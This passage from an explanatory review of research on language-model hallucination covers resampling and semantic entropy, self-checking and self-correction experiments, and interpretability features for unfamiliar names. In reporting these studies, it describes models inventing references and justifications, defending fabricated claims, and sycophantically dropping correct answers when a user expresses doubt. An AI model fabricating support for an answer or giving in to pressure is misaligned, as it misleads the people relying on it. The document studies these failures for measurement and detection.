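Here *β* is a positive constant and Δ measures how far training has raised the better reply's log-probability relative to the worse one's. The loss falls as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, so training always pushes Δ higher. Huang and colleagues argue that this widens the gaps between logits even for facts the model has never learned.

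The mathematics covers only the replies in the training pairs, so it doesn't show why a model should become more certain of a wrong answer to an unrelated trivia question. The experiments support the idea better. Mistral-7B made 1,630 near-certain errors after one pass through the training data with DPO, and 2,409 after eight. Capping *β*Δ reduced the errors after eight passes to 1,559, but those after one pass only to 1,591, so the cap would make little difference to a short training run.

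### Whether the prompt format explains the increase

The base models' prompt contained an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two solved examples. The assistants' prompt had the same instruction but no examples, and it was wrapped in the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. To find out how much the template contributed, the researchers removed it for three assistants.

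| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Assistant with chat template | Assistant without it | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The figures don't support the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. Without the template, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, and most of it disappeared for the other two models. What remained was still 4 to 14 times the base model's count, so the weights probably matter too.

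Even that is uncertain, because the assistants' bare prompt differed from the base models' prompt, although the paper calls them identical. The assistants' prompt contained only the question, without the two examples or the instruction to reply with a name. Without that instruction, an assistant may answer in a full sentence, which tends to have a lower average token probability because it can be phrased in many ways.

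Elsewhere in the study, an early assistant version of Mistral-7B, which usually answered in sentences of about ten tokens, made only 13 near-certain errors, compared with 186 for its base model. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.80, they counted more errors for the assistant than for the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The bare prompt may therefore have made the effect of the weights look too small. The missing examples could have pushed the result in either direction. A fair test would give the base model and the assistant the same text.

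In each row of the table, the two assistant columns show results from the same weights. On the same questions, LLaMA-3-8B made six times as many near-certain errors with the chat template as without it. A change of prompt can therefore affect how confident a model is in its errors, and a program that flags low-confidence answers would miss many more errors with the chat template.

### Detecting errors by asking again

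If a model is guessing, its answers to the same question should differ across samples. Manakul, Liusie and Gales used this idea in 2023 for SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several replies and checks whether they support each sentence of the original reply. It needs no reference text and no access to the model's internals.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, compares meanings instead of wordings. As Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe it, the method samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and calculates

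SE = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose somebody asks a model ten times when the University of San Diego was founded. Seven answers give 1949, two give 1851 and one gives 1952. "1949" and "It was founded in 1949" belong to the same group. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten answers agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be 2.30.

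Researchers usually evaluate such methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

*Decoding Memories* (2025) reports that SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.75 on two older models, Llama2-13B-Chat and Falcon-7B-Instruct, depending on the set of questions. SelfCheckGPT therefore did better than chance, but it would produce many false alarms.

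Some false alarms are hard to avoid, because answers can vary for good reasons. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gave each of these answers in turn would have high semantic entropy without making a mistake.

Resampling requires a temperature above zero. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding effects, so the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A developer who wants repeatable output can still show the user the greedy answer and sample others in the background.

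### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested detection methods on four models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

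Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The lower range nearly follows from the definition, because a self-consistent error has zero entropy in the samples that define it, and no right answer can have less. If the model words a right answer in several conflicting ways, that answer has higher entropy than the error, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

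Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors, but resampling misses a greater share of those that remain. The models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for newer ones.

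Huang and colleagues tested repetition at several temperatures, using 1,000 near-certain errors from two assistants and ten samples per question.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B, same error | Mistral-7B, right answer | Qwen3-8B, same error | Qwen3-8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 4% | 87% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 7% | 72% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 50% | 11% |

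Adding a top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.7 changed repetition rates by less than one percentage point. Raising the temperature reduced repetition, but mostly by replacing one wrong answer with another.

The researchers selected these errors for having a *p̄* of at least 0.95, so the errors were bound to recur often, though the paper describes them as stable features of the model. A three-token answer at the threshold has an overall probability of 0.95³, or 86%, at a temperature of 1, and more at lower temperatures. The 68% and 72% are therefore repeat rates for near-certain errors, not for all hallucinations. Spracklen and colleagues did not select for confidence, so their results are better evidence of how often hallucinations repeat in general. When they repeated their prompts, fewer than half of the invented package names came back every time.

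The same selection affects the paper's most striking claim about detection. Huang and colleagues report in the text that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in the assistants. Neither figure appears in the tables. The closest results there are for self-consistency, a simpler measure of how well the samples agree, which had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B.

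That test used only near-certain answers, both right and wrong. Both kinds nearly always repeat, so any method based on agreement should score close to 0.5. If the 0.78 for base models comes from a wider range of answers, the two figures aren't comparable. Post-training plausibly makes resampling less useful, since it produces more near-certain errors, but this comparison doesn't establish by how much.

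The researchers also tried resampling as a remedy. Four assistants answered each question five times and abstained if fewer than 60% of the answers agreed. This voting eliminated 1.5% to 6.3% of the near-certain errors. Running the models again with greedy decoding eliminated 0.5% to 3.7%, perhaps because of rounding or small differences in scoring. Voting therefore achieved very little beyond what a rerun did.

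Semantic entropy can also fail on newer commercial models. Pawar and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4, and took ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 for most of their seven question sets. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. Among questions that produced a hallucination, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

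The models' answers may not have been identical, even with the 99% figure. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Two sentences that differ only in a date or an amount can easily end up in the same group, although at most one of them is right.

A variant of the method supports this explanation. It skips the grouping and uses the degree of similarity between answers directly. For GPT-5.4, this raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques. The samples must therefore have differed in small but important ways that the grouping missed, which accounts for some of the apparent failure of resampling on newer models.

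A higher temperature produces more variation, but the variation is not always useful. Pawar and colleagues combined semantic entropy with token probabilities and varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. On the ambiguous trivia, the AUROC was highest, at 0.70, with a temperature of 0.5 and dropped to 0.46 with a temperature of 1.2. On questions that required several facts, it was highest with a temperature of 1.2. A developer would have to find a suitable temperature for each kind of question.

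Asking a different model may work better than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. Disagreement between two models gives the user a reason to check an answer that one model would have repeated 16 times out of 16, although it doesn't show which model is right.

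## Experiments that ask a model to check its own answer

Asking a model whether an answer is right gives it a different task from asking the original question again. To state the final score of an old basketball game, a model has to pick one pair of numbers from hundreds of plausible pairs. If the user asks whether the score was 98–91, the numbers are already in the input and the model can reply with a single word. "No" is also an ordinary reply to that question, whereas few people answer "What was the score?" by disputing that the game took place.

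A model doesn't necessarily check a claim in its input just because the claim is false. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) put false statements such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney" in short texts and then asked models about them. Eight small models built on attention, the design behind most chat assistants, repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time in the longer texts, even for facts they had answered correctly without the text. The prompt included worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so the task required the models to repeat "Sydney". Asking the same models to check the statement would give them a different task.

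The change of format also makes scores hard to compare. Guessing is right about half the time on balanced yes-or-no questions and almost never on basketball scores. A checker that always says "no" catches every false answer, but it also rejects every true one. Judging a checker therefore requires both its hit rate, the share of false answers it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, the share of true answers it rejects. Several well-known experiments report only the hit rate.

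### The probability a model gives to its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) describe a way to measure self-checking in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and programming. They then gave each model a new prompt containing the question and its "proposed answer", with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it assigned to (A), which they call P(True).

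Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the models' answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without solved examples, but with 20 of them it matched how often the answers were actually right reasonably well. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. For example, "James Monroe" may look acceptable as the third US president until the model also sees two samples of "Thomas Jefferson". A user who types "is that true?" into a chat window gives the model neither solved examples nor other sampled answers.

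Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to have trouble judging its own answers, because it has already rated them plausible. Their results support this: models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. Performance also depended on how the model had to reject an answer. When the researchers replaced an option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, although it was well calibrated on true-or-false questions.

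They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on story completion. A model can therefore have some information about whether it will fail before it has an answer to check, though part of that information may be about which questions are hard for everyone.

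Newer models can also be better at checking than at answering. *The Future of Facts* tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, the researchers asked for the value, then asked whether the true value was correct and whether an altered one was. On games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The researchers supplied the altered scores, so the test doesn't measure how well GPT-5.4 checks its own answers. It would probably reject fewer of the wrong scores it had produced itself.

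To find out why models can be better at recognising correct answers than producing them, researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. A model may therefore get a fact it has rarely seen wrong when asked for it, but recognise it when shown.

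But checking also has weaknesses. When the researchers changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to check. Similarly, on pop charts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. More reasoning made OpenAI's models accept more statements, both true and false. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, abstained on most questions about the less well-documented facts but did not abstain when asked to check them.

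### Asking about invented references

Fabricated references suit this kind of experiment because a search engine can usually show whether a title exists. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title a hallucination if Bing found no exact match for it. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 76.7%.

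The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles. They asked directly whether the reference existed, repeating the question ten times at a temperature of 1 and using the share of "yes" replies as a score. They also asked an indirect question, who had written the work, in three separate sessions and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. They took the indirect approach from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions because invented details are less likely to match.

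For GPT-4, the best direct question separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.887, and the indirect question reached 0.878. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind of question worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model. GPT-4 invented nearly half of its references, but the same weights contained enough information to identify many of them as invented.

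When asked directly whether a work exists, a model tends to say yes if the title sounds likely, such as a survey of a well-known topic. Asking who wrote the work can fail when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Asking who wrote a work can also make a real paper look invented if the model never learned its authors.

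Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination isn't entirely a problem of training, since the same model can catch it when prompted differently. This seems right for GPT-4, but their scores don't show that the model used knowledge of which papers exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and found that the invented ones look different, for example by listing fewer authors. A simple classifier that used only the text of the reference reached an AUROC of 0.876, and 0.834 on models it had not been trained on. Agrawal's models saw only titles, but titles may have telltale features too, so a model might reject an invented title partly because it sounds invented.

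The same audit tested ordinary requests that didn't ask for sources, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. The request for references therefore seems to trigger the fabrication, as does a request for the configuration options of dotenv-vault-lite.

### Defending an early answer

A model can also fabricate support for an answer it has just given. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It answered "no" and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said it wasn't.

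"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions in the first set were whether a given number was prime, and every number was. Those in the second were whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Those in the third gave a list of flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. These questions usually take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT began its reply with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%, and both models gave a justification with every wrong answer.

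The researchers then presented the false claim from each justification to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call the rejected claims snowballed hallucinations and attribute them to the model staying consistent with its opening word rather than to a lack of knowledge.

All the claims in this check were false, so it measured only how often GPT-4 rejected false claims. This matters most for the prime numbers, where GPT-4 wrongly said "no" when asked if the number was prime, then correctly said "no" when asked if 13 was a factor. The senator and flight questions are better evidence because GPT-4 first said "yes" and then rejected the claims it had made to support that answer. Including true claims would have shown how much of the 87% came from a general tendency to say "no".

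If the early commitment causes the problem, delaying it should help. When told to think step by step, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. In the remaining errors, the models had committed at an early step in the reasoning instead of at the first word, and they could still reject about 95% of their false claims when asked about them separately.

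Later work suggests that longer reasoning doesn't always stop a model from fabricating. In one case from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b expressed doubt at first but then reasoned its way to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The paper interprets this as a sign of confirmation bias, but the percentages depend on the length of the reasoning. If the high-effort reasoning was 2.7 times as long, the wrong answer appeared after about the same number of words in both. Better evidence of the bias is that the models kept returning to the wrong answer and often added invented details.

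*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the point at which 18 Qwen and Llama models commit to an answer. In 16% to 47% of the assistant versions' hallucinations, the model still gave the right answer a non-trivial probability at that point. This share rose with model size. When a larger model hallucinates, it is thus more likely to have had the right answer available, so a separate check should be able to catch a larger share of its hallucinations.

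Sadi and colleagues tested the snowball idea on obscure facts and got a different result. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three assistants, including GPT-OSS-120B, and kept 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. No model corrected itself in any of them. The researchers then replaced the first wrong fact and let the model continue. When they substituted the right fact, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors just as much. When asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases.

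They conclude that the models had no suppressed knowledge to recover on these questions. That is persuasive for the right answers, but asking the question again doesn't test whether a model would reject its earlier answer. In the birthday example, a model that can't name the right date can still rate its guess as probably wrong. The fall in later errors is also hard to interpret, because the researchers chose answers that had gone wrong, and almost any change to the text might have produced a better continuation.

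### Agreement between answering and checking

All the experiments so far look at false answers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) instead measured how often a model's verdict agrees with its answer, whether or not either is correct. In their opening example, ChatGPT in September 2023 answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?"

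A model that approved every answer would always agree with itself, so the researchers also had it judge answers it had been asked to get wrong. In arithmetic, they asked the model for one correct and one incorrect answer and then had it judge them. In trivia, they asked for a correct and a misleading answer, put the two in random order and asked which was correct. Chance agreement is 50% in both tasks.

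| Model | Arithmetic | Trivia | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 89.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 95.3% | 75.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4% | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9% | 79.9% | 59.9% |

GPT-4's average is lower than GPT-3.5's mainly because of a task that required writing as a person who disagreed with the assignment. On trivia, GPT-4's checks agreed with its answers 95% of the time.

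A model that fabricates a reference counts as consistent if it then confirms the reference and inconsistent if it rejects it, so high agreement is not always good. Li and colleagues raised Alpaca-30B's agreement from 60% to 93% by training it on its own consistent pairs of answers and verdicts. Both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate, so in this case the training didn't simply teach it to confirm its mistakes, though the consistency score alone couldn't have shown this.

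Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, use a stricter test. They take a whole set of candidate answers and compare the scores a model gives them when it generates with the scores it gives them when it checks. They found a large gap in question answering and other tasks, and their training method closed about 32% of it on average. A perfect match may be the wrong target, though, because some correct answers are more common things to say than others. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* therefore corrects the generator's score for each answer by subtracting how likely the model is to give that answer when asked for a wrong one. Training with this correction raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the verdicts worse.

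Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposes that models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They report robust support from tests on text and images, though the results varied by task. *The Future of Facts* suggests reconciling this with the other evidence by distinguishing kinds of checking. Testing a possible factor of 9,677 takes one division, whereas finding a factor may take many. Recognising a basketball score needs a weaker memory than recalling it. But judging a piece of writing may require as much skill as producing it, and the judgement is itself hard to check.

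A model checking an invented package has no calculation to do and no stored fact to recognise, so its answer depends only on how familiar the name is and on the model's tendency to answer "no".

### Asking a model to correct itself

Correcting an error takes more than detecting it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a common three-step procedure in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again with access to the review. The model receives no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

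| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

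Accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its 6.5-point drop in mathematics amounts to 13 questions, but the losses for Llama 2 are far too large to be due to chance. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the loss, but no wording produced a gain.

Earlier studies had reported that models improved their answers by checking them. Huang and colleagues found that those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A model that was already right never had to review its answer, so checking could not lower its score. With this help, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues also had copies of one model debate each other. With nine replies per question, debate scored 83.0%, below the 88.2% from a simple majority vote.

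These are tests of reasoning in models from 2023, and newer results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction both with and without outside information, though the gains are steadier when outside information is available. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on the type of task. That would make sense, because a model can redo a calculation but can't recover a fact it never stored.

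Models seem to have trouble checking their answers partly because the errors are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models react to errors in their own output and to errors from outside. After outside errors, the models produced more words that signal a correction, such as "but" and "wait": 180% more on one set of mathematics problems and 74% more on another. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after the model's own error, the gap shrank by 89% on average. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start to without prompting, probably because the example conversations developers use to train assistants rarely show a speaker stopping to correct a mistake.

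### Right answers given up under doubt

A review prompt that makes a model reconsider wrong answers will also make it reconsider right ones. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four recent models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some of the models gave up correct answers, while others kept them. Differences in the models' initial accuracy did not fully explain this.

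"Are you sure?" is a poor check because people rarely say it to someone they believe, so a model that has learned this pattern may take the question as evidence that its answer was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this effect in eleven frontier models with about 760,000 short exchanges, each compared with a copy that lacked the user's challenge. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt. The models most swayed by one kind were often not the most swayed by the other. When the reply had to be "yes" or "no", pressure also shifted the models towards "no", so a one-word check can make a model look more sceptical than it is.

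They also found that models changed their answers in different ways. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would not show this difference.

When challenged, small models are more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, and from a wrong answer to the right one in 12.5% and 14%. Some imbalance is expected, since a question often has only one right answer but many wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the two rates become equal in models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

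When a model is usually right, challenging its answers lowers its accuracy even if it reverses right and wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a challenge makes it change 20% of its right answers to wrong ones and 20% of its wrong answers to right ones. It loses 16 right answers and gains 4.

### The same conversation, a fresh one, another model or a search

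Asking the model to check its answer in the same conversation is the easiest method and probably the least reliable, yet lawyers have relied on it to confirm court cases that a chatbot had invented. The model is continuing a text that includes its earlier answer and any sign of what the user wants to hear, so it may defend a fabrication when asked politely or give up a correct answer when the user sounds doubtful.

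A fresh conversation removes the earlier commitment. Zhang's and Agrawal's checks both worked this way, and both asked about a single claim instead of the whole answer. *Self-Correction Bench* comes closest to directly comparing the two settings, and its results favour presenting the answer as somebody else's. The user should leave out any hint that the text came from the model, because in *Who Flips?* (2026), a test of seven frontier models, the models gave up correct answers more often when a counterargument was attributed to themselves. But a fresh conversation uses the same weights, so a wrong fact the model has learned will pass the check as easily as it did the first time.

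Another model has different weights and may not share the error. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations on which three or more models agreed. But this filter favours famous papers, because only one model may cite a real but obscure paper. Models also share some mistakes. *The Future of Facts* found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right over 90% of the time on stock-market prices, but failed on the same questions at over twice the rate expected by chance.

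A search can provide information that no model has stored. Looking up an npm package in the registry shows whether anyone has registered the name, but not whether the package is safe. References are harder to check. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference-lookup tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and found them useful as an early warning. But the tools sometimes misread a reference, and their databases have gaps and incomplete entries, so a failed search doesn't prove that a paper is invented.

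The model also has to use what the search finds. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to act on clear and accurate feedback, and that this was the main reason errors remained after several rounds. For package names, it would be safer for the surrounding software to query the registry and block the install command than to pass the result back and rely on the model to correct its mistake.

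### How many errors a check leaves

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them (20%) false, and that a checker rejects 80% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. The checker catches 160 false answers and misses 40. It also rejects 80 true answers. The user is left with 760 answers, of which 40, or 5.3%, are false. A third of the 240 rejected answers were true.

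In general, if *f* is the share of false answers, *h* the hit rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of accepted answers that are false is

*f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

The table compares this checker with a lenient one, a suspicious one, and one with the rates that GPT-5.4 achieved on basketball scores.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors that remain | Good answers lost | Accepted answers that are false |
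|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 11.6% |
| Example above | 80% | 10% | 40 | 80 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 rates | 88% | 20% | 24 | 160 | 3.6% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 40% | 10 | 320 | 2.0% |

The suspicious checker leaves the fewest errors, but it rejects 40% of the good answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If a person or a search tool rechecks them, most of the 320 good answers may be kept. If the model has to write new answers instead, it will replace some good answers with wrong ones.

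The ratio of false alarms to errors caught is worse when errors are rare. If only 2% of the 1,000 answers were false, a checker that catches 80% of false answers and rejects 10% of good ones would catch 16 errors and reject 98 good answers, about six for every error caught. A user who saw so many false alarms might soon start to ignore them.

Running the check twice helps only if the second check makes different mistakes. If the two checks made mistakes independently, a second pass over the 760 accepted answers would reduce the number of false answers from 40 to 8, but it would also reject another 72 correct ones. If the model repeated its mistakes, it would accept all 40 false answers again.

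## Evidence from inside the model

A false reply doesn't show why the model gave it. When GPT-4 invents a reference, its computation may contain no sign that the title is unfamiliar, or a sign that has too little effect on the reply. To tell these cases apart, researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, and in some experiments they change those numbers. Developers have to do the same with their own models because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they don't understand how models do most of what they do.

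These experiments require access to the weights. Outside researchers therefore use open-weight models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### How researchers read and change a model's activity

A model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single token. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to compute the logits for the next token.

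The simplest way to read this activity is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers. They run the model on many questions, record the list *h* at one layer, label each question (for example, by whether the name in it is real), and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*P*(real) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

matches the labels as well as possible. If the probe also works on new questions, the model's activity contains information about whether a name is real. But the model may not use that information. Models make more errors about obscure names, so a probe that has only learned to recognise obscure names will predict errors even if obscurity has no effect on how the model replies.

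A sparse autoencoder finds patterns without labels. It is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

Training keeps most of the amounts *a* at zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature. They look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "unknown entity". The name is their interpretation and may be wrong.

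To find out whether a direction affects the reply, researchers have to intervene. One way is steering, which replaces *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets the strength. Simhi and colleagues used this method. Another is ablation, which removes the direction or switches off a component. The prompt and the weights of the rest of the model stay the same, so any change in the reply must come from the intervention.

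A large enough change can damage a model in ways that look like a meaningful effect. A good experiment therefore also tests random changes of the same size, which Simhi's experiment did not do. If a strong push along a direction changes the reply, the direction can affect behaviour, but it may not be what normally determines that behaviour.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

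The researchers then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and they worked for all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on known names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". A typo in a familiar name can therefore activate a feature for unknown names, which may help a model detect the error.

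They found these features in the base model but tested them in the chat version, using 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, Gemma 2 2B abstained on some of them. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown entity" feature, the model abstained on nearly all of them, for every type of name. It even declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they changed the weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, abstention fell sharply. This second result is especially useful because the change only removed something from the model, whereas strengthening the feature meant adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream.

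The evidence for the "known entity" feature is weaker. Strengthening it reduced abstention only slightly on average, but had a clear effect in one example. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Familiarity with a name also seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts about it. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. In an experiment that used random changes as a control, strengthening the "unknown entity" feature reduced the weight these heads gave even to known names.

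The same features affected a simple form of checking, in which the researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature on known names made "yes" less likely, and strengthening the "known entity" feature on unknown names made it slightly more likely. Without intervention, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. So one familiarity signal can influence both answering and checking, but the replies can still be inconsistent because each type of question has its own default.

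Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It was also active on news sentences about undisclosed or unexplained events, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They didn't steer with it, so the result shows only that the feature predicts errors.

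### A default of declining

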